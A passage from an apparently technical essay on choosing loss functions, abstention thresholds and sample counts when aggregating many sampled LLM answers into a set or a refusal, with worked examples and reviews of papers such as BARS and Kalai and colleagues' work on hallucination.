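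Some of the ordinary methods did worse than that. On Qwen3-4B, greedy decoding had an average loss of 1.045 and a single random response had 1.022, so returning nothing for every question would have beaten both. An empty answer would also have done better on a summarisation task, where Tomov and colleagues broke each summary into facts and kept those that at least half of the sampled summaries contained. Their method had the lowest loss for every model, but its losses ranged from about 1.6 to 2.0, and an empty summary would have had a loss of 1.

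An invented example shows how far declining to answer could, by itself, lower the loss on MAQA. Suppose beam search has an average loss of 0.70 on 80 of 100 questions and 1.66 on the other 20, where most of its answers are wrong. Its overall average is 0.892, the same as Gemma-3-4B's. Replacing its responses to those 20 questions with empty sets adds no correct answers but lowers the average to 0.76, most of the way to the 0.729 that the Bayes-optimal sets achieved.

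Empty sets probably don't explain all of the actual improvement. A method that picks the lowest-risk response can return an empty set only if the model gave an empty response, and this method already beat beam search on four of the five models. It accounted for about three quarters of the total reduction in loss for Qwen-2.5-72B, about half for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a third for Gemma-3-4B and none for Gemma-3-12B. The rest could come from empty sets, from dropping a few doubtful answers from a longer list, or from combining answers that never appeared together in one response.

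F1 could help separate these explanations because an empty set has an F1 of 0 on these questions, so declining can never raise F1. We would expect small F1 gains like these if much of the Hamming gain came from leaving answers out. But this is weak evidence, because Tomov and colleagues also describe a method for choosing the best set under F1, so the F1 results may come from different sets.

Tomov and colleagues don't report how often the returned sets were empty, although they say the method makes abstention possible. Without that number, we can't tell from the table whether the rule gives better answers or mainly answers fewer questions. A direct test would make beam search abstain on the questions where the half-vote rule returned an empty set, then compare the two again, so that any remaining difference would come from the non-empty sets.

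Their measure of how well Bayes risk predicts errors doesn't show the effect of saturation either. It excludes pairs of questions whose returned sets have the same loss. All empty sets have a loss of 1, so it excludes every pair of declined questions and can't show whether the risk orders them sensibly.

### Correcting the vote shares first

The half-vote rule treats a vote share of 60% as a 60% chance that the answer is correct. Even if the two differ, the rule makes the right choice about a given answer as long as its vote share and its real chance of being correct are on the same side of one half. If answers with 60% of the votes are correct only 40% of the time, the rule includes answers that it should omit.

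Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Calibration*, used questions with known answers to try to fix this. They fitted a function that estimates how often answers with a given vote share are correct, and included an answer if its estimate was at least one half. In a new run on MAQA, this lowered the normalised loss from 0.74 to 0.62 for Gemma-3-4B and from 0.54 to 0.49 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. A simpler correction, which moves every share towards or away from one half by the same rule, changed nothing because it never moves a share across one half.

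These gains may overstate what a user would get. The candidates included correct answers that no response had given. All the other candidates came from the responses, so any candidate with no votes had to be correct. The fitted function could have learned to include candidates with no votes. That would lower the loss in the experiment but be impossible in use, where nobody supplies the missing answers. *Task-Aware Calibration* doesn't report whether this happened.

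In the same paper, declining to answer produced the whole improvement for three of the four models on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. A correct answer scored 1, declining scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1/3. Before the correction, the three models scored between −0.20 and −0.18. After it, they declined every question, which raised their scores to 0 but also reduced their coverage to 0.

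## Choosing the loss: the same samples can yield nothing, one answer or every answer

The half-vote rule follows from the Hamming loss, which treats a wrong inclusion and an omission as equally bad. Other losses can give a different set from the same samples. For example, if three responses are {Pacific}, {Atlantic} and {Indian}, the Hamming loss gives the empty set, but another common measure gives all three oceans.

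### Four ways to score the same three responses

The exact-match loss is 0 if the returned set is identical to the correct one and 1 otherwise, so a near miss gets the same loss as a set that is entirely wrong. The other two measures, F1 and Jaccard similarity, are higher for better matches, so subtracting them from 1 turns them into losses. F1 is twice the number of answers that the two sets share, divided by the sum of their sizes. Jaccard similarity is the number of shared answers divided by the number of distinct answers in the two sets together. For example, {Pacific, Atlantic} and {Pacific} have an F1 of 2/3 and a Jaccard similarity of 1/2.

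These are the averages over the three responses:

| Returned set | Hamming loss | Exact-match loss | F1 | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | **1** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Any one ocean | 4/3 | **2/3** | 1/3 | **1/3** |
| Any two oceans | 5/3 | 1 | 4/9 | **1/3** |
| All three | 2 | 1 | **1/2** | **1/3** |

Exact match gives a three-way tie between the single oceans, F1 selects all three, and Jaccard rates every non-empty set equally.

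When each response has one answer, a set of k answers with a combined vote share of P has an expected F1 of 2P/(k + 1) and an expected Jaccard similarity of P/k, the average vote share of its members. Maximizing expected Jaccard similarity therefore selects the most common answer, as self-consistency does, though adding answers that tie with it leaves the expected similarity unchanged. For F1, Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues (2013), in *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers*, give a stopping rule that they credit to del Coz and colleagues. The rule adds answers in descending order of vote share and stops when the combined share of the k answers already in the set is at least k + 1 times the share of the next one.

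| Votes in 20 responses | Hamming | Exact match | F1 | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 for A, 6 for B | {A} | {A} | {A} | {A} |
| 11 for A, 9 for B | {A} | {A} | {A, B} | {A} |
| 9 for A, 9 for B, 2 for C | empty | {A} or {B} | {A, B} | {A}, {B} or {A, B} |
| 1 each for 20 answers | empty | any one answer | all 20 | any non-empty set |

In the last row, F1 returns all 20 answers even though that set has an expected F1 of less than 0.1.

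Whether it is better to return everything or nothing depends on facts that the samples don't contain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Each date has a vote share of one third, as with the oceans, so F1 would return all three. But Kalai's birthday is in the autumn, so that set has a true Hamming loss of 4, compared with 1 for the empty set. For the oceans, where the reference answer is {Pacific, Atlantic}, returning all three has a loss of 1 and the empty set has a loss of 2. The vote shares are the same in both cases, but the designer knows that a person has only one birthday and that a country can border several oceans.

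### F1 and the empty set

If every response names at least one answer, the empty set shares nothing with any of them, so its expected F1 is 0. Any set containing a sampled answer scores higher, so maximizing expected F1 never yields the empty set here, however widely the answers are spread.

Responses that name nothing can change the result. The F1 of two empty sets is 0/0, so its value is a convention. Waegeman and colleagues set it to 1, which makes the expected F1 of the empty set equal to the fraction of responses that are empty. Suppose the model also responds "I don't know" once, and the software encodes this as a row of zeros. The set of all three oceans now scores 0.375 and the empty set scores 0.25. After a second "I don't know", the set of all three drops to 0.3 and the empty set rises to 0.4, making the empty set the best prediction.

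If the software sets 0/0 to 0 instead, the empty set always scores zero, so it can never beat another set. Suppose 19 of 20 responses correctly say that no ocean borders Switzerland and one says the Atlantic does. The software would return {Atlantic}, because that set scores above zero and the empty set doesn't. Waegeman and colleagues use this convention for Jaccard, so the choice can differ between measures even within one paper. It's worth checking which convention a software library follows before using either measure to decide when to abstain.

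F1 also depends on which answers occur together. Waegeman and colleagues give an example with two distributions, which can be written as ten responses each:

- Five responses name only A, two name only B, two name only C and one names only D.
- Five responses are empty, two are {A, B}, two are {A, C} and one is {A, D}.

In both cases, A has a vote share of 50%, B and C have 20% each, and D has 10%. The expected Hamming loss of any set is the same in both cases because it depends only on vote shares. F1 selects {A} in the first case and the empty set in the second.

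The best set under F1 can even include an answer with fewer votes than one it leaves out. In another of their examples, 39 of 100 responses contain only A, 40 contain B and five other answers, and 21 are empty. The best set under F1 is {A}, because matching one answer in a list of six adds little to F1.

Trying every possible set would take too long when there are many candidates, so Waegeman and colleagues find the best set of each size separately. For sets of size k, a response with s answers gives each of its answers a credit of 2/(s + k). The algorithm averages these credits over all the responses and takes the k answers with the most credit. It then compares the best set of each size with the empty set. For two oceans, each ocean gets a credit of 2/3 from one response in three, or 2/9 on average, so the pair scores 4/9, as in the table. Tomov and colleagues use this algorithm for sets.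 No similarly efficient method is known for Jaccard in general, and Waegeman and colleagues report a common belief that none exists.

Using the half-vote rule when the goal is F1 can reduce expected F1 by more than 0.5, the maximum reduction given by Waegeman and colleagues. If 49 of 100 responses are A, 49 are B and 2 are empty, the rule returns the empty set, which has an expected F1 of 0.02, while {A, B} has 0.65.

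### Pricing errors and omissions

F1 has no setting for how harmful a wrong answer is. The weighted Hamming loss does, because it charges a for each wrong inclusion and b for each omission. Including an answer with vote share p has an expected cost of a(1 − p), and leaving it out has an expected cost of bp. Including it is at least as good when a(1 − p) ≤ bp, which rearranges to

p ≥ a/(a + b).

The rule depends only on the ratio of the two penalties. The table applies it to the three-ocean example and to the earlier set of 20 responses, in which the Pacific had 85% of the vote, the Atlantic 60% and the Indian Ocean 15%.

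| Cost of wrong inclusion (a) | Cost of omission (b) | Threshold | Three oceans with 1/3 each | Shares of 85%, 60% and 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1/4 | all three | {Pacific, Atlantic} |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | empty | {Pacific, Atlantic} |
| 3 | 1 | 3/4 | empty | {Pacific} |

If the penalty is a = 1 for a wrong inclusion and b = 3 for an omission, returning all three equally common oceans has an expected loss of 2, and returning none has a loss of 3. With a = 3 and b = 1, the losses are 6 and 1. The rule switches from returning none to returning all three at b = 2a. If 20 responses give 20 different answers, it switches at b = 19a. Greater dispersion makes an empty answer more likely, but a large enough ratio of b to a will always make the rule return every answer.

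The penalties can also differ between answers. In *Reliable Multilabel Classification*, Nguyen and Hüllermeier (2019) derive the expected loss with a separate pair of penalties for each label. If a system lists possible causes of chest pain, leaving out a heart attack could do far more harm than leaving out a strained muscle, so a heart attack should need fewer votes to be included.

### One answer or none

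When a question has one correct answer, a simpler scoring rule has the same effect. Kalai and colleagues propose 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above 0 only when p is greater than t. A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

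The half-vote rule corresponds to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. The Hamming loss is 0 for a right answer, 1 for no answer and 2 for a wrong answer, and subtracting each loss from 1 gives scores of 1, 0 and −1. With the weighted loss, the penalty is a/b and t is a/(a + b). The rule is also Chow's reject rule with a loss of 1 − t for declining, so a loss of 0.2 for declining gives t = 0.8 and a penalty of 4.

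On SimpleQA Verified, the penalty of 1/3 of a point for a wrong answer puts the threshold for answering at 25%. The three models that ended up declining every question had earlier scored about −0.2. If they were answering every question then, they were right about 10% of the time, so declining was the better policy under those rules.

A system following such a rule only needs to determine whether the probability is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 0.8, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

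### Does right-or-wrong grading reward guessing?

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which is the same scoring rule with t = 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining to answer is never the best choice under this rule. "I don't know" always scores 0, whereas a guess with any chance of being right has a positive expected score. If two models differ only in that one answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will score higher.

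Kalai and colleagues argue that this helps explain why models still state falsehoods confidently after post-training, a later stage of training often meant to reduce such errors. Developers want their models to do well on the main benchmarks. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, grades on a scale from 1 to 10, but its criteria may still give "I don't know" a lower score than a fair response containing a falsehood.

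They think adding more tests for hallucination won't be enough while the main benchmarks reward guessing, so they want existing benchmarks to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A model that answers only when its confidence exceeds t can then do well at every threshold. If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, a model that abstains often will do better under some penalties and a model that abstains rarely will do better under others, so the ranking depends on a penalty the models weren't given.

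The proof about guessing is sound, but it gives weaker support to the explanation of how models behave. It shows how a test-taker should answer to maximize its score, not how much benchmark grading influences a model's training. The paper doesn't report an experiment that compares the same model trained under both kinds of grading. Right-or-wrong grading is also reasonable when the aim is to find out what a model can do, because a penalty makes the score depend on the model's willingness to take risks as well as its knowledge. Stating the threshold reduces this problem, but a model that misjudges its own confidence will still lose points for reasons unrelated to the question.

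Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that any threshold in a general benchmark is somewhat arbitrary, because the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does in practice, which varies with the user and the application. They note that their three categories don't distinguish errors by severity or include other ways to express uncertainty, such as hedging or asking the user a question. They count a longer response as an error if it contains even one falsehood, though they accept that the number of falsehoods should matter. Under that definition, {Pacific, Atlantic, Indian} is as wrong as {Indian}, although the Hamming loss against the reference answer is 1 for the first and 3 for the second.

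### Paying for a longer list

By the 1990s, pattern recognition researchers had a way to return several possible answers instead of just one or none. Chow's rule either picks one class or rejects the input. Ha's class-selective rejection, which Le Capitaine and Frélicot describe as an extension of Chow's rule, can return a subset of the classes. For example, a program reading a smudged character could return "O or Q" and rule out the other letters.

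*Set-valued classification* (2021), a survey of methods that return sets, treats this as a trade-off between error and set size. Its expected loss is the probability that the set misses the correct class, plus a fixed penalty λ for each class in the set. A class is worth including if its probability is at least λ. For questions with one correct answer, this is the weighted Hamming rule again, with λ equal to a/(a + b). A designer who can't decide how to weigh errors against set size could instead choose an average set size and find the threshold that produces it. This requires sample questions but not their answers.

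Ha (1997), in *Comparison of class-selective rejection rules for OCR*, tested three such rules on character recognition, using a neural network to estimate class probabilities. The theoretically optimal rule did better than the heuristic ones. This was not guaranteed, since the rule is optimal only if those estimates are accurate.

The penalty doesn't have to be the same for every answer. In *Classification Under Partial Reject Options* (2022), it can depend on the size of the set, and the next most probable class is included if its probability exceeds the increase in the penalty. Suppose the first answer has no penalty and each further answer adds 0.3. A 9–9–2 split then gives {A, B}, and 20 different answers give a single one, chosen arbitrarily. The half-vote rule returns nothing in either case. In *Optimal Decision Rule with Class-Selective Rejection and Performance Constraints*, the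 designer lists the permitted sets, and can leave out the empty set if the system must always answer.

A fixed threshold can still give odd results because probabilities add up to 1, so raising one class's probability leaves less for the others. Le Capitaine and Frélicot describe two alternatives that avoid such "unnatural decisions" by comparing classes with each other, using either the differences or the ratios between their probabilities. In the 9–9–2 split, a ratio test could keep A and B, which have 9 votes each, and drop C, which has less than a quarter as many.

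### Declining item by item

Under the Hamming loss, an empty set can mean either "none" or "can't say". Nguyen and Hüllermeier's method distinguishes the two by allowing three decisions about each candidate: include it, exclude it or leave it undecided. Leaving a candidate undecided adds a fixed loss c, and a wrong decision adds a loss of 1.

The expected cost of the better decision is min(p, 1 − p), so the system decides only when this is at most c. If c is 0.2, it includes candidates with at least 80% of the vote, excludes those with at most 20%, and leaves the rest undecided:

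| Candidate | Vote share | Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific | 0.85 | include | 0.15 |
| Atlantic | 0.60 | undecided | 0.20 |
| Indian | 0.15 | exclude | 0.15 |

The total is 0.5, compared with 0.7 when the system has to decide about every ocean. In the three-ocean example, each candidate has a vote share of one third, so all three are undecided. If the model had been asked about Switzerland and only one response in 20 had named an ocean, the system would have excluded that ocean. Neither result includes an answer, but a user can see that the candidates are undecided in the first and excluded in the second. If c is 0.4, the system excludes all three US oceans and returns an ordinary empty set, so the distinction depends on the loss for leaving a candidate undecided being low enough.

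Nguyen and Hüllermeier tested the method on six standard datasets for programs that attach several labels to one input, using a simple statistical model to predict each label. The average loss, including the penalty for undecided labels, was often much lower than when the program had to decide every label or none. The method's design partly explains this. When c is 0.05, leaving a label undecided adds very little to the loss, and if the probabilities are accurate, the option to leave only some undecided can't raise the expected loss. The experiments, which didn't involve language models, mainly show that the estimated probabilities were good enough for the method to work.

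Nguyen and Hüllermeier also allow a penalty that rises by less for each additional item left undecided. For example, a person who already has to look up one ocean might need little extra time to look up a second.

The method works less well with F1, because replacing a wrong decision with an undecided one can lower the score. The method's efficient algorithm for F1 also assumes that labels occur independently, which is unlikely for answers that tend to appear in the same list.

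### Matching the loss to the use

| Use | Suitable loss | Result when votes are widely scattered |
|---|---|---|
| A test with no penalty for guessing | exact match | the most common answer |
| A factual question where an error does harm | penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer | no answer unless one exceeds t |
| A list of leads for a person to check | weighted Hamming, with omissions costing more | a long list |
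| Entries that go straight into a database | weighted Hamming, with wrong inclusions costing more | few entries or none |
| A checklist that a person can complete | partial abstention | many undecided items |

F1 is useful for comparing systems on questions with short and long lists of answers, because it always lies between 0 and 1. It is a poor choice for deciding when to abstain, because maximizing expected F1 returns more answers as the samples disagree more. But if a benchmark reports F1, a system tuned with the Hamming loss may look worse than it is. Tomov and colleagues cite earlier work in which choosing responses by expected loss worked better when the loss matched the evaluation measure.

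The hardest part of using a weighted loss is choosing the weights. It can help to ask how many wrong entries someone would accept to gain one more correct entry. If the answer is r, the threshold is 1/(1 + r). A researcher who would read nine irrelevant papers to find one relevant paper should use a threshold of 10%, or two votes out of 20. An editor who would rather miss three correct entries than publish one wrong one should use 75%, or 15 votes out of 20.

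## How many samples to draw before declining

A threshold of 15 votes out of 20 does not account for sampling error. The vote share is only an estimate of the model's probability of giving an answer, and another 20 responses to the same question could move an answer near the threshold to the other side. Drawing more samples reduces this error, but each one requires generating another full response.

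### Sampling error near one half

Suppose the model gives an answer with true probability 0.6, so the half-vote rule should include it. In 20 independent samples, the answer gets fewer than 10 votes about 13% of the time, and the rule wrongly leaves it out. An answer with true probability 0.4 gets at least 10 votes about 24% of the time. If the other responses are scattered, the system then returns that answer when it should return nothing.

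This table shows how often the rule makes the wrong decision about one answer:

| True share | Right decision | 5 samples | 20 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | include | 6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.60 | include | 32% | 13% | 2% |
| 0.55 | include | 41% | 25% | 13% |
| 0.45 | omit | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| 0.40 | omit | 32% | 24% | 3% |
| 0.20 | omit | 6% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

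Five samples are nearly enough to tell whether an answer's true share is above or below one half when that share is 0.8 or 0.2, but 100 are too few when it is 0.55. Near one half, the standard error of a share estimated from n samples is about 0.5/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

Going from 5 samples to 20 doesn't lower the error rate at 0.45, because the rule includes ties and 10 out of 20 is a tie. An odd number of samples avoids ties. With 21 samples, the error rate is 17% at both 0.6 and 0.4.

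These mistakes add little to the Bayes risk. Wrongly omitting an answer with a true share of 0.6 adds 0.2. At a 13% error rate, the average increase is about 0.03 per answer. This may be why Tomov and colleagues found that even a few samples gave a lower Hamming loss than beam search on questions with several answers. The loss kept falling as they drew more. But a user would notice whether they got an answer, even when answering and declining have almost the same risk.

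The estimated risk also depends on the number of samples. With one sample it is always 0, because the returned set matches the only response. An answer with a true share of exactly one half should contribute 0.5 to the risk, but the estimate averages 0.31 with 5 samples, 0.41 with 20 and 0.46 with 100. A system that declines when the risk exceeds a threshold chosen with 20 samples would therefore answer too often if it drew only 5.

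All these figures assume that the samples are independent. Separate requests with the same prompt normally produce independent samples, but responses that continue from the same reasoning are not independent. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026) uses a standard formula from survey statistics, in which n samples with a correlation of ρ are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, 20 samples are worth about 7 independent ones, and no number of samples is worth more than 10. Extra continuations of the same reasoning help estimate how often that reasoning leads to a given answer, but not how often the model would have reasoned that way.

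### Temperature and truncated sampling

More samples give a better estimate of the response distribution at one temperature, but changing the temperature changes the distribution itself. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If three one-token answers have probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 at a temperature of 1, they have about 0.55, 0.34 and 0.11 at 0.5. For the same model, the half-vote rule should therefore return nothing at a temperature of 1 and the leading answer at 0.5.

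Truncated sampling can have the same effect. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Setting top-p to 0.8 removes the third answer and raises the probabilities of the other two to 0.56 and 0.44. At 0.9, all three answers remain and the set is empty again.

A low temperature can reverse the ranking of the answers when responses contain reasoning. Suppose one opening word has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to answer B, while two others have 0.3 each and always lead to A. At a temperature of 1, A gets 60% of the votes. At 0.3, the probability of the first word rises to 57%, and so does B's share of the votes.

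Experiments show that lower temperatures make models look more certain. *HACK* (2025) measured semantic entropy for Mistral models at temperatures of 1 and 0.5, and at 0.5 found more wrong answers that looked certain. *Seer Self-Consistency* (2025) uses the entropy of a first round of answers to decide how much computation each question gets in a second round. Lowering the first round's temperature reduced the measured entropy, which saved time but lowered accuracy.

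A high temperature adds variation that has little to do with what the model knows. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) uses whether entropy falls at every step of a model's reasoning as a signal of reliability. Responses with this pattern were more accurate than other responses by 23.1 percentage points at a temperature of 0.3, 16.6 at 0.5, 21.9 at 0.7 and 14.4 at 1.0. With 300 questions per setting and no steady trend, these figures don't identify a best temperature.

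Questions respond differently to temperature, which makes it hard to convert a threshold from one temperature to another with a formula. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) measured next-token entropy, or uncertainty about the next token, in a small Qwen3 model. On easy and medium questions, entropy rose much faster with temperature in wrong responses than in correct ones. On hard questions, correct responses could also have high entropy.

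Default sampling settings also differ between models. The models in *Generating with Confidence* (2023) had a default temperature of 1 and no top-p truncation, except for LLaMA 2, which had a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9. Tomov and colleagues also used each model's defaults, so the same half-vote rule may be stricter for one model than for another. A threshold depends on the temperature, top-p, top-k and number of samples used to choose it, so changing any of them requires a new threshold.

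### Stopping early

The simplest way to save samples is to stop once the remaining responses can't change the result. With a limit of 20, an answer is guaranteed inclusion once it has 10 votes, so if the first 10 responses agree, the other 10 can't remove their answer. An answer is ruled out once 11 responses lack it. If the first 12 responses give 12 different answers, no answer can still reach 10 votes, and the system can decline immediately. *How Many Posterior Samples?* (2026) describes this kind of early stop for sensing systems that classify what they observe.

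The same paper shows how to allow for sampling error. A rule that requires more than 70% of 32 votes needs 23, but a class with a true share of exactly 70% would pass about half the time. Requiring 28 votes reduces that to about 2%. For the half-vote rule with 20 samples, requiring 15 votes instead of 10 means that an answer with a true share of 0.5 passes only 2% of the time. But an answer with a true share of 0.6 then passes only 13% of the time, and one with 0.8 passes 80% of the time. An empty set from this stricter rule no longer suggests that every answer's true share is below 0.5, because 20 samples may have been too few to show that one was above it.

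Stopping as soon as the evidence seems strong enough creates another problem, because each check gives the samples another chance to pass by luck. Early methods mostly did not correct for this. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) traces adaptive stopping to Aggarwal and colleagues, who in 2023 stopped sampling once the answers agreed sufficiently. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes several later rules. One of them, Early-Stopping Self-Consistency (ESC), stops when all the responses in a recent window agree. Others divide a shared budget among many questions according to their difficulty or uncertainty.

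Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, give a version of the half-vote test that can be checked after every response. It works like a series of bets. Each answer starts with a capital of 1 when it first appears. The capital grows when a later response gives the same answer and shrinks otherwise. If the answer's true share is one half or less, its capital doesn't grow on average, so it is unlikely ever to become large. The test certifies an answer as having a majority when its capital passes a limit, which is higher for answers that appeared later. This keeps the chance of ever certifying an answer without a true majority below a chosen level, such as 10%. A second model that rates the responses helps set the bet sizes, but poor ratings only slow the test down.

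With their settings and a 10% error level, seven identical responses in a row are enough. The number of samples needed grows quickly as the true share approaches one half. Their formula is for very small error levels, so it is only a rough guide at 10%, where it gives about 6 samples for a share of 0.9, 110 for 0.6, 460 for 0.55 and 2,900 for 0.52.

They evaluated this on 500 competition mathematics problems with the small model Qwen2.5-3B and a limit of 512 responses per problem. The test certified an answer to 65.2% of the problems, and 94.5% of those answers were correct. On the other problems, it reached the limit and returned its best guess. Overall accuracy was 78.0%, so only about 47% of the guesses were right. Declining instead of guessing would have given coverage of 65% and a selective risk of 5.5%.

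With that limit, the average was 196 samples per problem, compared with 16 when the limit was 24, and overall accuracy was only 3.6 percentage points higher. Reaching the limit doesn't show that the leading answer's share is below one half. The test only checks whether the share is above one half, so sampling can reach the limit whether the leading answer has 52% or 10%.

### BARS: stop, spend the budget or refuse

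Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BARS*, make refusal one of the possible results of sampling. Their rule, Budget-Aware Refusal Sampling, follows the gap between the vote shares of the two most common answers:

1. Draw a response, update the counts and compute the gap.
2. Subtract a margin for sampling error. If the remaining gap is large enough, treat the leading answer as established. Otherwise keep drawing, up to a limit on this exploration stage.
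3. For an established leader, continue until a certain number of responses in a row agree, then return the most common answer overall. The software chooses the length of the run to keep the estimated error below a target.
4. If the limit arrives first, check whether the rest of the budget could settle which answer leads. If it could, spend it all and return the most common answer.
5. If it couldn't, refuse.

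The check in step 4 passes if (K − 1) × exp(−Nd²/2) is no greater than the target error, where K is the number of answers seen so far, N is the number of samples left, and d is the gap after subtracting the margin.

In the tests with a language model, the budget was 16 responses, the target error was 2%, and step 2 required a remaining gap of at least 0.3. Any question that reached step 4 therefore had a gap below 0.3 and, even with only two answers, would have needed at least 87 more samples to pass the check. So the option to use the rest of the budget could not have applied to these questions. Liu and colleagues report that it was never used in their simulations either. They say they kept it for logical completeness, but in practice the rule either stopped early or refused.

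Liu and colleagues generated 16 responses per question with Qwen2.5-7B and applied every rule to the same responses. They used 80 questions from GSM8K and 80 from MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Accuracy in the table is calculated only on answered questions, but the average sample counts include refused ones.

| Rule | GSM8K samples | Answered | Accuracy | MATH samples | Answered | Accuracy |
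|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARS | 6.21 | 81.2% | 93.8% | 7.76 | 50.0% | 82.5% |
| BARS without refusal | 7.71 | 100% | 88.8% | 11.76 | 100% | 73.8% |
| ESC, three in a row | 4.26 | 100% | 88.8% | 6.04 | 100% | 73.8% |
| Always 8 | 8 | 100% | 88.8% | 8 | 100% | 70.0% |
| Always 16 | 16 | 100% | 88.8% | 16 | 100% | 73.8% |

On GSM8K, BARS used 22.3% fewer samples than drawing a fixed eight per question, and it declined 18.8% of the questions. Most of the saving came from declining, since the version that always answers used only 4% fewer samples. ESC used fewer samples than BARS on both datasets and was as accurate as drawing a fixed 16 per question, so the reason to use BARS is that it can decline questions.

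The abstract describes the refused MATH questions as ones the model couldn't solve, but the most common of the 16 responses was correct for 26 of the 40, and for 10 of the 15 refused GSM8K questions. The refused questions were still harder than the answered ones. If a correct answer earns one point and a refusal earns nothing, BARS scores higher than always answering with 16 samples only when a wrong answer loses about two points or more. Liu and colleagues note that the confidence intervals overlap on both sets, so 80 questions are too few to show that accuracy improved.

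### The cost of a guarantee

Those results come from what Liu and colleagues call the practical mode, which uses a margin of about two standard errors at the current sample size and has no guarantee. If all the responses so far agree, the estimated variance and the margin are both zero, so the rule needs a minimum number of samples before it can stop.

The certified mode uses a wider margin that remains valid however often the software checks the samples. The next table gives the minimum number of samples this mode needs before it can treat a leader as established, assuming at most ten possible answers and a 5% chance of error. The first column of sample counts uses the margin in Liu and colleagues' software, and the second uses the slightly wider margin that their proofs require. The last three columns come from 2,000 simulated questions at each gap, run in the practical mode with a limit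 of 200 samples.

| True gap | Certified, software margin | Certified, proof margin | Practical, average samples | Practical, answered | Practical, errors among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20,500 | 21,800 | 103 | 47% | 2.4% |
| 0.4 | 1,600 | 1,960 | 39 | 97% | 0.05% |
| 0.8 | 92 | 199 | 14 | 100% | 0% |

An error here means returning an answer that isn't the most probable one in the simulated distribution. The practical mode made few errors when the gap was large. At a gap of 0.05, it declined to answer 84% of the questions, and 26% of the answers it did give were wrong. The lack of a guarantee therefore matters most when the gap is small.

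Better methods could reduce the number of samples needed for a guarantee. In another simulation with a gap of 0.8, the fully guaranteed version used 997 of its 1,000 samples. A less cautious way of choosing the run length in step 3 reduced that to 90, and neither version made an error in 300 runs. But Liu and colleagues also prove that, in the simplest case of two answers, the number of samples any reliable rule needs grows with 1/gap², so halving the gap requires about four times as many samples.

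### A clear leader is not always a majority

BARS tests whether one answer is ahead of the next, while the half-vote rule tests whether it has at least half of all the votes. Suppose one answer has a true share of 0.40 and six others have 0.10 each. The gap of 0.30 makes the leader easy to identify, but the Hamming set is empty because no answer has half the votes. If two answers have shares of 0.52 and 0.48, the Hamming set contains the first, but a rule that requires a clear leader would abstain because the gap is only 0.04.

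| True shares | Half-vote rule | Gap test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 and 0.15 | one answer | clear leader |
| 0.40 and six at 0.10 | empty | clear leader |
| 0.52 and 0.48 | one answer | no clear leader |
| 20 at 0.05 | empty | no leader |

The two disagreements have different causes. With shares of 0.40 and 0.10, no number of samples will make the tests agree, because the gap test checks whether the top answer is ahead and the half-vote rule checks whether it has a majority. With only two answers, the one that is ahead also has a majority, so the results differ at 0.52 and 0.48 only because the gap test requires a margin and the ordinary half-vote rule doesn't. If the half-vote rule also required a margin, as in Singh and Chowdhury, it would usually leave this question unresolved too.

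*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) gives a test with a guarantee for the most common answer. It compares an answer chosen in advance with its closest rival and allows for answers that haven't appeared yet. This test can eventually certify a leading answer with 40% of the distribution, whereas a majority test should never do so. The appropriate test depends on the loss, because exact match only requires knowing which answer leads, while the Hamming loss requires knowing which answers have at least half of the votes.

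More samples are worth drawing when a reasonable number of them could plausibly settle that question. If a model gives two answers with probabilities 0.52 and 0.48, a set built from 20 samples contains only the first answer 48% of the time, only the second 34% of the time, and both 17% of the time. The set is never empty, because at least one of the two answers always gets at least half of the votes. Finding out which answer is more likely could take thousands of samples, and would show only that the model slightly prefers it. A system that stops at 20 should record the question as unresolved, along with both vote counts, so that nobody later mistakes the returned answer for a stable preference.

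## Setting a threshold that limits wrong answers

An answer that gets half the votes doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance of being right, even if the vote share is measured precisely. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, found a similar mismatch between confidence scores in general and actual performance. The models' average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while their average loss ranged from 3% on extracting data fields to 80% on NQ Open, a set of factual questions.

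A calibration set can correct vote shares, as in *Task-Aware Calibration*. If the leading answer gets about half of the votes on each of 200 calibration questions, and 60 of those answers are right, then a leading answer with half of the votes has about a 30% chance of being right. Designers need this conversion if they set a confidence threshold based on how much harm errors and omissions cause. If they only want to limit errors, they can instead count how many wrong calibration answers would have passed each threshold.

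### Conformal abstention

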